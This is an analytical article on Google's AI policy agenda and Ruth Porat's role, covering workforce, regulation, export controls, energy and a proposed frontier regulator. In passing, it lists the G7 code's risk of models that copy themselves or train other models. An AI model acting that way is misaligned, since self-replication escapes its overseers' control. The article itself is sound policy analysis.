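# Ruth Porat and Google's AI Opportunity Agenda

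## Porat's role and what Google asked governments to do in November 2023

The AI Opportunity Agenda is a policy paper that Google published on 14 November 2023. In it, Google urged governments to pursue the benefits of artificial intelligence as well as limit its risks, and made recommendations on infrastructure, the workforce, and the use of AI by public bodies and businesses. According to *Google at APEC 2024* (Bhatia, 2024), Google released the paper at the 2023 meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Regional versions came later. Ure presented one to Southeast Asian governments in January 2024 (*An AI opportunity agenda for ASEAN*), and Google addressed another to the European Union that October (Google, 2024). Google also produced a two-page leaflet, *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States*.

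Ruth Porat, who has argued for much the same programme, has a background in finance. Her last post at the bank Morgan Stanley was chief financial officer, according to Fortune's *Ruth Porat*, and she took the same job at Google in May 2015. In July 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet (2023), announced that she would become President and Chief Investment Officer of both companies on 1 September. She remained finance chief until Anat Ashkenazi succeeded her on 31 July 2024, a date Alphabet (2024) had set in advance, so she held both jobs when the agenda came out. The newer job covers Alphabet's investments, including the "Other Bets" outside its main business. According to Alphabet, it also includes dealing with policymakers and regulators on "employment, economic opportunity, competitiveness, and infrastructure expansion", a duty still listed in the Milken Institute's speaker biography,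 *Ruth Porat*.

Porat's remit overlaps heavily with the contents of the agenda, but Kent Walker, Google's President of Global Affairs, presented it. Porat is not named in the paper or in the post that introduced it, *An opportunity agenda for AI* (Walker, 2023). Her documented link to the agenda came later and concerns its workforce recommendations. In April 2024, she announced a $75 million fund for AI training in *Our newest investments in infrastructure and AI skills* (Porat, 2024). A later Google web page, *Helping American workers benefit from AI’s opportunities*, includes a statement by Porat about letting everyone "seize the economic upside the technology provides" above a reference to the agenda. This is evidence that Porat promoted part of the programme, but not that she wrote it. An economics paper she co-wrote in 2024 is a better source for her own argument.

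### The setting in 2023

Google had already published a broader set of proposals that May, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, with three pillars: opportunity, responsibility and security. Walker (2023) presented the proposals in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, dismissing calls for a halt to AI development as "unlikely to be successful or effective" and asking instead for proportional, risk-based regulation. Under such regulation, the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm, so a system that helps decide who gets medical treatment would face far more duties than a spam filter.

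In the white paper, Google defined high-risk systems by their intended use, as applications with a material risk of significantly harming people or property, or of cutting people off from essential services. Under its proposal, companies would have to document each such system's purpose, known risks and known inappropriate uses. Independent experts from inside or outside the company would assess the risks, and the company would disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. Penalties would be proportionate, and companies would get a reasonable chance to fix problems.

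Under the security pillar, Google also addressed the risks of the most powerful AI systems. It asked governments to support joint research on AI safety and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions. It suggested that governments consider thresholds of size or capability above which a system might need additional oversight.

By November, the G7 governments had responded to AI risks by agreeing on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code under which developers should test their systems before release and throughout their life. The risks it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

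The United States went beyond voluntary guidance on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a system to behave dangerously. An interim threshold applied the requirement to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order was two weeks old when Google published its agenda in November 2023. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

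Walker cited both documents when he presented the agenda. He wrote, "It's time to widen the aperture on this work." He told a Fox Business reporter that responsibility and opportunity are "two sides of the same coin" and complained that people forget AI is much more than a chatbot (*Google releases 'AI Opportunity Agenda' for policymakers*).

### Infrastructure and innovation

The first part of *The AI Opportunity Agenda* starts from a division of labour in which governments pay for basic research and expensive shared equipment, such as supercomputers, and private companies build products on top. Google's main proposal in this part is a Global Resource for AI Research, a pool of computing power, data and software that several governments would set up together for academics, start-ups and smaller firms. It was modelled on the National AI Research Resource, which was then only a proposal in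 the United States. Google wanted the global version to also reach researchers in developing countries and help those countries train their own developers. The paper contains no budget for the resource, list of founding members or rule for sharing computing time.

Google also recommends public-private partnerships, projects that government and companies fund or run together. Its example is an AI institute in Sofia, Bulgaria. Google helped launch the institute by paying for cloud infrastructure, and the institute worked with Swiss technical universities to recruit researchers. The European version cites a larger example, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, which draws on €1.3 billion of public money from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme and the same amount from private investors.

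Google's other large request was that governments use trade agreements to protect "trusted cross-border data flows", since AI developers move data between countries. It argued that data from more places and more kinds of people can reduce bias in a model. It also saw signs that governments were backing away from digital trade rules, and warned that this could lead to separate national AI models that work poorly together. It therefore called for a renewed effort on such rules at the World Trade Organization and in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, and for more public and private money for subsea cables.

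### Four legal recommendations

*The AI Opportunity Agenda* covers law mostly in this first part, under the heading of "pro-innovation" frameworks. Google accepts regulation in principle, repeating its line that AI is too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. It then proposes four policies for every country.

The first is coordination across agencies. A dispute about data, for example, can touch privacy, cybersecurity, trade, health and law enforcement at once, and Google argues that a single agency deciding it alone would neglect some of those interests. It wants a standing body in which the agencies weigh the trade-offs together. (This is a close relative of the case against one-size-fits-all rules that followed in 2024.)

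Google's second request, on copyright, is concrete. It asks for exceptions that let developers train models on publicly available data. Google calls such a framework "one strong predictor" of whether a country will lead in AI, but cites nothing in support. The May white paper paired fair use of copyrighted material with "choice and control" for publishers and creators over the reproduction of their works. In November, Google dropped that phrase and instead asked lawmakers to hear from users, scientists, researchers and "the creators using these tools", which leaves out creators who object to the tools.

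The third recommendation is risk-based regulation. Google proposes that regulators identify which party has most control over preventing a given harm and hold that party accountable. It could be the developer, who builds the AI model, the deployer, who puts it to use in a product or service, or the user. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to screen loan applicants, for example, much of the duty would fall on the bank, because it chooses the task, knows the applicants and can check the decisions for discrimination. If the same model gave a stranger workable instructions for a weapon, the developer would usually be better placed to prevent that. The principle is sensible but incomplete, because control is often shared and Google offers no method for dividing responsibility when it is.

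The fourth is privacy and security by design, which means building protection for personal data into a system from the start. Google says people should get notice and controls over their data, and a model's outputs should not expose that data. But it also wants privacy law to preserve the ability to process publicly available data. The copyright and privacy recommendations thus both protect training on material from the open web.

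Google adds that governments should audit their existing regulations for gaps, overlaps and contradictions before they write new ones.

### The workforce

Google is more candid about uncertainty in the second part. It expects AI to raise productivity and create new occupations, but concedes that generative AI can automate non-routine mental work and so may affect more kinds of jobs than earlier technologies. It also warns of "skill atrophy". If software takes over the routine tasks on which beginners learn a trade, they may never learn it. Google leaves open the question of how to prevent this.

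Google proposed a global AI corps, a set of training programmes that would give workers hands-on practice with AI in their own jobs. In its leaflet for the United States, Google adapted this into an American AI Corps and added "AI clinics" at community colleges, where students would train on real work.

The other is AI adjustment assistance, for workers whose jobs AI changes or removes. The idea is based on trade adjustment assistance, which helps workers who lose out to foreign competition. *The AI Opportunity Agenda* acknowledges that past programmes of this kind have not prepared displaced workers well enough. Google wants the new one to act like a trampoline, returning people quickly to better work, and to focus on lower-wage workers and on rural or underserved communities. But the paper describes a range of training options and mentions no income support. It also does not estimate how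 many people might need help or say who would pay. It cites as models the "GI Bill for AI" that Senator Maria Cantwell had proposed and Singapore's national training programme.

Google also made smaller requests, asking governments to make AI literacy part of ordinary education, open clearer immigration routes for AI experts, and commit to training new researchers within a short period such as 18 months. On education, it warned against narrow advice such as "learn to code", since AI may take over basic coding.

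### Adoption and "Enabling Regulation"

The third part of *The AI Opportunity Agenda* rests on a claim, stated most plainly in Walker's post, that the winners of technology competitions are often those who deploy best rather than those who invent first. Google asks each government to assess where AI could improve public services, beginning with tools that already show promise, such as flood forecasting in India and Bangladesh. Officials would need training, and private-sector specialists could join the government temporarily as AI Fellows. Because procurement rules often slow the purchase of new technology, Google also recommends "cloud-first" standards, under which agencies would consider computing services rented over the internet first. Google sells such services, which is relevant to the later question of whose interests the agenda serves.

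For small businesses, Google proposes digital coaches, training in underserved communities, and low-interest loans and grants. To support these proposals, it says that 91% of small businesses using AI reported success in raising revenue, reaching customers or increasing productivity. The figure comes from a 2023 report by Constant Contact, which sells marketing software to small businesses. It covers only firms that had already chosen to use AI, so it is weak evidence of what other firms would gain.

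This part closes with a passage, "Enabling Regulation", in which Google asks regulators to consider which rules would help businesses adopt AI, as well as which would reduce risk. Google sets out three rules of its own.

1. *Fit the requirements to the application.* The same model might draft advertisements or summarise medical records, and the law should treat the two differently.
2. *Expect the same of AI and non-AI systems.* Google's reason is that an imperfect AI system can still improve on the process it replaces. If a clinic's existing method misses one tumour in ten, a regulator should not refuse an AI tool that misses one in twenty because it is not perfect.
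3. *Let companies comply through technical standards.* A business could show that it meets a shared standard and would not have to prove its case afresh to every regulator. In May Google had named the ISO 42001 series, international standards for managing AI, as an example.

The second rule works well where an older process does the same job and someone has measured its errors. It is much less useful for a model with abilities that no earlier product had, because there is nothing to compare it with. Ure repeated the third rule to Southeast Asian governments in January 2024, presenting common standards as a way to cut compliance costs for small firms.

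### What Google itself promised

Nearly everything above is a request to governments. Google introduces its own promises in *The AI Opportunity Agenda* with the words "We commit", and all of them concern the workforce. It would update its career certificates, which are short job-training courses, to prepare people for AI. It would help build up the Economic Opportunity Coalition, a cross-industry group, to open AI-related jobs to more people. It would also support research on worker preparedness through its Digital Futures Project and apply the findings. That project gives grants to think tanks and universities from a $20 million fund, which Axios had reported two months earlier in *Google pledges $20 million for responsible AI fund* (2023). Google also lists earlier efforts, including a $100 million fund to support learners on its certificate courses.

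The promises carry no amounts or deadlines, but Google later announced funding. In April 2024 Porat announced a fund to give one million Americans free training in AI skills through groups such as Goodwill, and on the same day she announced $3 billion for data centres in Virginia and Indiana. By November 2024 Bhatia was describing a global AI Opportunity Fund of $120 million. The agenda contains no comparable commitments on safety, such as testing models before release, reporting results to governments or accepting outside audits.

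Google also says little about the most severe risks. It acknowledges public worry about mistakes, false information and inequality, and it wants risk-based rules partly to encourage agreement on "the most severe concerns related to AI", but it never describes those concerns. Google praises the G7 code, but its agenda omits the weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models in that code. It also omits the alignment research Google had requested in May.

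Google presents the November paper as a companion to the May one, with a focus on opportunity, and readers could find the safety proposals in the earlier document. That could explain much of the difference between the two, but the November paper also advises governments on how to regulate, and its advice differs from May's. In May, Google had asked governments to consider extra oversight for systems above a certain size or capability, and the executive order then imposed reporting duties on that basis. In November, Google recommended a framework "focused on applications", with no threshold for the model itself.

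## The economic case and the argument against a single AI rule, 2024

Two months after Google published the agenda, Porat made a more personal case for AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. On 16 January 2024 she told the interviewer David Rubenstein that her own breast cancer had helped her understand what AI could do for medicine. According to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CFO Cites Cancer Experience to Explain AI Optimism* (2024), Porat had learned of Google's progress in using AI to detect metastatic breast cancer early, and she called her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to ask whether the advance mattered as much as she hoped. The oncologist told her that no other technology could democratise healthcare. Porat added that AI can draw on so much data that its diagnoses may be "better than what specialists can do".

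Her evidence for this was one doctor's opinion. A year later she made a narrower claim to the American Society of Clinical Oncology, saying that a pathologist working with AI outperforms both a pathologist without it and the algorithm alone (Dataconomy, 2025). If the benefit comes from the combination, a regulator would have to test the doctor and the software together.

Porat's published quotations from the Davos interview concern medicine, not regulation. Ian Bremmer, president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, said at the same meeting that there could be no one-size-fits-all strategy for regulation, according to GZERO Media's *On AI regulation, governments must step up to protect our social fabric*. Google's Walker used the phrase that June.

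### An argument from economic history

Porat's fuller argument appeared on 31 January in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether AI would raise living standards generally and what governments would have to do to bring that about. Porat and Walker are two of the six authors, all from Google or Alphabet, who describe their contributions as equal. The paper carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of either company, but its last chapter cites the AI Opportunity Agenda and adopts its three parts.

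The paper's argument starts from general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine or electricity that change work across a whole economy. These technologies have many uses, keep improving and lead people to invent things that depend on them. The paper argues that AI will probably qualify, but notes that blockchain and nanotechnology were once candidates too and have so far proved more limited. It sees a need for such a technology because US productivity growth fell from an average of 1.7% in the decade before the financial crisis to 0.5% in the decade before the pandemic. As early evidence that AI could help, it cites call centres that resolved 14% more issues per hour and programmers who finished set tasks 55% faster, though the programming figure comes from GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant.

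The authors are more cautious about how quickly such gains spread. Electricity did little for manufacturing until owners rebuilt factories that had been laid out around a single source of power, such as a water mill. The authors expect AI to need similar investment in new business processes. Wages can lag as well. British pay stagnated for about half a century while industry advanced, a period economists call the Engels' pause. The authors also worry about who will be left out. Nearly three billion people had no adequate internet access, and the accounting firm PwC estimated that the United States and China would take almost 70% of AI's economic value.

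The paper also discusses a danger that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson named the Turing Trap. If developers concentrate on imitating what people already do, employers will tend to use AI to replace them, whereas tools that extend people's abilities can make their work more valuable. The paper suggests that governments fund research on AI that extends people's abilities and give businesses incentives to adopt it, and that labour organisations help decide how it is used.

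The rest of the paper's programme follows the agenda. The paper explains that retraining schemes for workers displaced by trade often required people to give up income while they retrained, in return for uncertain later earnings. It says that AI schemes must deal with this problem, but, like the agenda, it proposes nothing to replace the lost income.

### Tasks, jobs and the question of speed

The paper's central claim about employment is that technology tends to replace tasks rather than jobs. It cites a study of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, which found that automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. This offers limited reassurance, because an occupation counts as surviving even if most of its workers leave. By the paper's own figures, agriculture's share of US employment fell from 60% in 1850 to less than 5% in 1970, yet farming survived as an occupation.

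Their figures on cars address the total number of jobs more directly. Between 1910 and 1950, cars displaced over half a million US jobs, including those of carriage and harness makers, but created about 7.5 million in factories, dealerships, repair shops and other businesses. For personal computers, they give 3.5 million jobs lost and at least 19 million created between 1970 and 2015. Both sets of figures come from a McKinsey report that James Manyika, another of the six authors, co-wrote.

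These totals support the claim that new technology need not cause mass unemployment. They are much weaker evidence about what happened to the harness makers, who may not have found work in the new garages. Some of the 7.5 million would also have had other jobs if nobody had invented the car. The comparison with AI depends on the new work still needing people. People had to repair and sell cars, but an AI system that takes over office work may also be able to do much of the new office work it creates.

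The paper says that it does not presume the future will be entirely like the past, and it acknowledges in one sentence that AI may bring change faster than in previous eras. This concession is important because the speed of change affects how well workers can adapt. If an occupation shrinks over forty years, many of its workers can retire and their children can train for something else. If it shrinks over five, those workers have to start again in mid-career, and the forty-year totals for cars are a poor guide to how they will fare.

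By late 2026 there was some evidence on this point, much of it about people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assists with it, as the Turing Trap would predict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also found that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

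In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a broader estimate. They found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million below the 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it had barely changed in the economy as a whole.

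The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its size also depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can observe. The figures for young workers are better evidence about AI's effect, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare more and less exposed occupations and control for how each firm was doing.

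Edlich and Slok (2026), however, detected no effect on employment when they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo. They did find a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and the lowest earners fared worst. An average over all ages could hide a fall in employment among beginners, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the studies also conflict on pay, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly through hiring and job numbers rather than wages.

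McKinsey researchers Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Workforce in motion* that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. They estimated that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) might have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

The 2024 paper's prediction that AI would not cause mass unemployment has held so far. Its distinction between tasks and jobs is less reassuring, because an employer that automates beginners' tasks can stop hiring beginners without eliminating an occupation or laying anyone off. It is unclear whether the agenda's adjustment assistance would reach graduates who never got a first job.

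### Why Walker opposed a single rule

Google also bases its argument about regulation on the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology. On 26 June 2024, Walker (2024) wrote in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* that there is "no one-size-fits-all regulation for a general-purpose technology like AI". He pointed out that governments have no Department of Engines and no single law for every use of electricity. Porat had co-written the economic premise five months earlier, but the conclusion about regulation is Walker's.

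Walker was writing as legislators from Connecticut to California proposed their own AI laws, and he counted more than 600 state bills. His alternative starts from the principle that whatever is illegal without AI is illegal with it, so legislators should look for gaps in existing law and fill only those. Existing agencies would enforce the rules in their own sectors, with technical expertise from a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an arrangement Walker calls "hub-and-spoke". The rules would be national, and regulators would focus on what AI systems produce rather than on the computer science behind them. On copyright, Walker said that website owners should be able to opt out of AI training through machine-readable tools, which gave publishers back some of the control that Google had left out of its November paper.

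Independent scholars agree with part of this. Coglianese and Crum (2025), a regulation scholar and a computer scientist, argue that a single prescriptive rule will not work for models that perform many functions and so create many different risks. But they also doubt that performance standards or liability after the event, which Walker relies on heavily, would be enough.

Walker argued in an essay for the Aspen Institute, *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, that developers cannot anticipate every misuse of a model. He wrote that they should be liable if they did not develop it reasonably or were not open about its limits, while deployers and users should be liable for misuse they control.

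To illustrate, suppose a company develops a model that can read text and images, and three customers build products on it: a spam filter, a system that decides on loans, and a tool that looks for cancer in medical scans. The table outlines how US law as of 2024 would apply to this example.

| Use | Regulator | Main duty | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Federal Trade Commission, under its general consumer protection powers | Do not mislead users about the service; no approval needed before release | Mainly the email provider |
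| Loan decision | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or a banking regulator | Do not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex; give applicants specific reasons for a refusal | The lender |
| Cancer screening | Food and Drug Administration | Show that the tool is safe and effective for its stated purpose, usually before sale | The toolmaker for defects; the clinic or doctor for careless use |

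Walker's argument is persuasive. A single law would either require clinical evidence for a spam filter or leave patients unprotected when the cancer tool is used. Existing agencies also know their fields. A banking regulator already understands what discrimination in lending looks like, while a new AI agency would have to learn it.

The arrangement works less well if the fault lies in the model that all three products share. If the developer issued an update that made the model less accurate, some emails would disappear, some applicants would be wrongly refused loans, and the screening tool would miss some tumours. Each agency would see only the failures in its own sector. NIST could compare them, but it develops standards and cannot make the developer repair the model. Under Walker's approach to liability, the developer would be at fault only if it had been careless or had failed to disclose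 the model's limits.

### The European version

Google made a similar case to the European Union in October 2024. The EU had already passed the AI Act, a broad law on AI, so Google accepted the act's aim of building public trust and asked for "proportionate implementation". It wanted regulators to weigh benefits against risks and to judge specific applications rather than the underlying model. It also opposed new privacy law for AI, arguing that Europe's general data protection law was sufficient, and considered the existing copyright exceptions for text and data mining "fit-for-purpose".

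Walker rejected a single AI agency for the United States, but Google's European agenda supported the AI Act's efforts to centralise supervision because they could reduce complexity, cost and legal uncertainty. Both positions may reflect Google's preference for fewer conflicting demands on companies. A new US agency would have added another regulator, while central supervision in Europe could spare companies from dealing with different authorities in 27 countries.

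### Dangerous capabilities without an application

A model can be dangerous before anyone builds an application with it, when rules for applications don't yet apply. A model that can find serious flaws in software or guide a person through making a pathogen has that ability when training ends. At that point, no lender or clinic is using it yet for an agency to supervise. Thieves could copy the model's weights before release, or an employee could misuse it. Existing criminal law would apply to the attacker, but probably only after the attack, and no company could pay for the harm done by an epidemic.

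Walker's June post did not resolve this problem. He praised President Biden's executive order, but none of his seven principles includes its reporting duty for the most powerful models, and in the last he calls for intervention "at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitors". The European law goes further. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing. These duties apply to the model's provider even if another company builds the product.

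A May 2026 article in Fortune argued that testing a model before release has limits because regulators cannot foresee every task, tool or setting, especially since some of the tools do not exist yet. It recommended continuous evaluation of systems in use. That is a good reason to keep testing after release, but a developer can check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon without predicting every use of it. Google's June 2026 paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, treated the most capable models as a separate problem and proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO.

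## Energy, exports and a proposed frontier regulator, 2025 and 2026

The FARO paper does not mention Porat by name. In her speeches and interviews in 2025 and 2026, she repeatedly discussed competition with China and electricity supply, and usually described regulation as something that could hold back investment.

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump rescinded the Biden order on AI, Porat said at Davos that a continued US lead over China "isn't a foregone conclusion". In Bloomberg's *Alphabet CIO Porat Warns US Lead Over China on AI Not Guaranteed*, she put the United States "probably a year plus ahead in models" and the West ahead in chips. She thought China was level, or slightly ahead, in the diffusion of basic capabilities. This was an awkward admission, because Walker had written in 2023 that the winners of technology competitions are often those who deploy best. However,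 Porat's request to the new administration was about investment. She wanted "bold and responsible" rules that were aligned across jurisdictions, and said she would not want to invest if a "patchwork quilt" of rules impeded investment.

Two days later she shared a panel with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who warned that AI could strengthen dictatorships. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025), Porat agreed and concluded that the West had to stay ahead, as defenders do in cybersecurity. She said this required a "pro-innovation regulatory environment that doesn't put sand in the gears". Her argument addresses only part of Amodei's worry. He also feared that AI might destabilise democracies from within, and a lead over China would not protect against that. Her argument also leaves open how much testing a government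 should require, since a safety test that delays a model by three weeks would use up little of a one-year lead.

### The export rule

Porat's most specific complaint was about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule limited exports of advanced semiconductors to many countries, including Switzerland and Israel, on national security grounds. At Stanford in 2025, Porat called it "befuddling" and said that countries cut off from US technology "will find an alternative approach", according to *Google’s ‘radical rethink’*, an account of the event by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, but Porat kept making the argument. In January 2026 she told an audience in Davos that heads of state say to her, "If the US is not here — we will work with China"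 (Goswami, 2026, *China could fill AI power vacuum, Google’s Porat warns*).

Porat's argument depends on what a government would do if it could not buy enough US chips. It might build its national computing centre with Chinese equipment, train its engineers to use that equipment and stay with the same suppliers for years. Or it might make do with fewer US chips because the Chinese ones were worse; Porat had said the West was at least a year ahead in chips. Her evidence is what heads of state have told her, but those negotiating with an American supplier have good reason to mention a Chinese one. Goswami saw "a bit of political expediency" in such warnings from AI executives generally.

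There is better evidence that Chinese AI is spreading abroad through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer of such models, told Fortune's editor that 70% of its usage came from outside China (Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). But those users may be choosing the models for their price, and looser chip export rules would not change that.

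### What Google asked of the AI Action Plan

In March 2025, Google responded to the White House's request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. In a summary of its comments, Google asked for export controls that would protect national security but still let American companies sell AI services abroad. It also asked federal and local governments to reform policy to meet "surging energy needs". Its other main requests were for faster government adoption of AI and US support for market-driven technical standards abroad. The summary lists energy first and omits workforce training, one of the three parts of the 2023 agenda.

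Google recommended a risk-based approach to AI applications "based on existing regulations", much as Walker had in 2024. It also wanted the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Federal preemption means that a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. It could override, for instance, a state's requirement that developers publish safety plans for their most capable models.

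A national rule makes sense for these models because a developer releases the same model in every state at once. But if Congress overrode state rules before writing federal ones, developers would have fewer duties until it wrote them, which could take years. In March 2025 Google offered little to fill that gap. It proposed that government and industry develop "protocols and benchmarks" for the potential risks of frontier systems, but did not say that developers would have to follow them.

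### Power for data centres

At Stanford, Porat had also said that the United States had underinvested in its power grid for two decades. She repeated the point that April at the Hill & Valley Forum in Washington, a meeting of technology executives and policymakers. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had just attacked Silicon Valley's support for a "climate extremist agenda" and praised coal plants as "incredibly clean". Porat told the audience that his comments were "fantastic", because realising AI's potential requires power. Jacobin's *Google’s President Loves Trump’s Anti-Climate Policies* (2025) criticised her remarks as a sign that Big Tech now put energy for data centres ahead of its climate commitments.

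In *Google President Praised MAGA Speech Slamming ‘Climate Extremist Agenda’*, a fuller version of the same reporting for the climate news site DeSmog, Dembicki writes that Google did not respond to a request for comment. Dembicki adds that Porat promoted a Google white paper on energy that named geothermal, advanced nuclear and gas with carbon capture but did not mention wind or solar. In July she also thanked President Trump for his "clear and urgent direction" on AI infrastructure and energy.

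The quotation alone is weak evidence for Jacobin's conclusion, because Porat gave the need for power as her reason and, when she elaborated, talked about nuclear energy and the grid. Google's emissions are stronger evidence. In 2020 the company pledged to run entirely on carbon-free energy by 2030, but its own environmental report shows that emissions were nearly 50% higher in 2024 than in 2019. In its June 2026 paper, Google says it has signed contracts for almost 35 gigawatts of new generating capacity worldwide over more than ten years. Even if all of that were clean, emissions could still rise if demand from data centres grew faster.

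At the Jackson Hole economic symposium on 22 August 2025, Porat listed AI's energy demands among its risks, along with unsafe use and the disruption of jobs. She said the public and private sectors would both have to "fortify against the downside", but proposed no rules for any of these risks. Her remarks, published as *AI breakthroughs are transforming industries, from healthcare to finance* (Porat, 2025), also described four opportunities: scientific breakthroughs, better delivery of services such as health care and education, economic growth, and stronger cybersecurity. As an example of the last, she cited Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches software for unknown flaws and had found one that only attackers knew about. She spent most of the speech on how banks could use AI.

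Porat's emphasis depends on her audience. She talked to central bankers about detecting money laundering, and told energy executives at the CERAWeek conference in March 2026 that "we are not full throttle on energy" (Kearney (2026), in *US needs more energy development to power AI, Google president says*). But she also began to talk more about energy to general audiences, and this changed what she said about skills. In 2024 she had announced money for AI training. At the Economic Club of New York on 17 June 2026, her main example of training was a programme for electricians, and she told the story of a widowed bartender in Missouri who was retraining through it.

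In the same conversation (The Forum with Becky Quick, *Unlocking AI’s Potential with Ruth Porat*), Porat said that tasks are changing "but not careers". She also said jobs will be destroyed, and that "some public policy work" would be needed to help people into new ones. She did not say what the policy should be.

### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Porat's fullest argument in New York was about household bills. She said data centres used about 4% of the grid's electricity and might come to use about 12%. According to Porat, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found that prices had risen more slowly in states with data centres than in those without.

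Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the grid has capacity to spare, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents for everyone. If the utility must spend another $50 million a year on lines and power stations to serve the data centre, the fixed cost rises to 12 cents, unless the data centre pays the extra.

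Porat said that Google pays for the infrastructure its growth requires, whether or not it ends up using it. She said the company also moves computing work elsewhere on very hot or cold days, which had freed the equivalent of one gigawatt across the country. Earlier in the year, she had signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising that Google would bear any rise in energy prices it caused (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Google’s Ruth Porat takes a rosy view of AI’s impact on communities*). Google wants Congress to write the pledge's terms into law.

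This commitment matters more than the study. Porat's claim about prices only goes up to 2024, and if data centres triple their share of demand, spare capacity will meet much less of their needs. Companies also tend to build data centres where power is cheap and plentiful, so prices in those states might have risen slowly anyway.

### Alphabet's spending

Alphabet's budget helps explain why Porat talked so much about power. The company spent $91.4 billion on capital projects in 2025. In July 2026 it raised its plan for the year to $195–205 billion, Shontell reports, and most of the money goes to technical infrastructure for AI. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than its operations brought in, and needed to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth to meet the plan, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

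A company that buys $10 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, then waits a year for a grid connection, loses roughly $2 billion of their value. In *The New Rules of AI*, a Fast Company interview from May 2026, Porat said that Google was "compute constrained" and that allocating its computing capacity was its biggest challenge. Faster permits and new power lines would therefore help Alphabet directly. They may still be good policy, but Porat has a large commercial interest in recommending them.

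### Two regimes for AI

In June 2026 Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, its most detailed proposal on regulation so far. Google divides AI into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and AI already in wide use, such as chatbots. A new body, the FARO, would oversee frontier models, which raise questions of national security. For AI already in wide use, Google opposes new regulatory regimes that duplicate or conflict with existing law but accepts amendments to that law.

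Some of the amendments are substantial. Google wants federal law to require watermarks or similar provenance data in the output of generative AI services, citing its own watermarking technology, SynthID, as an example. The law would also ban game-like rewards that encourage children to overuse chatbots, and require chatbots to pause and offer crisis resources when a user mentions self-harm. On energy, Google asks for faster federal permits and a grid-building programme on the scale of Eisenhower's interstate highways.

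### How FARO would work

Google models FARO on private regulators that an industry pays for and a government agency supervises. One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid under a federal energy regulator. Both agencies can overrule the private body they supervise. Google's comparison with the American Medical Association is weaker because doctors can practise without joining it and state boards issue their licences.

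AI companies would fund FARO, and independent directors would sit on its board alongside industry representatives. Google doesn't say which group would have the majority. It also doesn't specify which federal department would oversee FARO, but suggests Commerce, the Treasury or Energy. It argues that a private body could attract people who understand the technology by paying market salaries, and that some of them could hold security clearances. People disagree about whether an industry-funded regulator would be independent enough.

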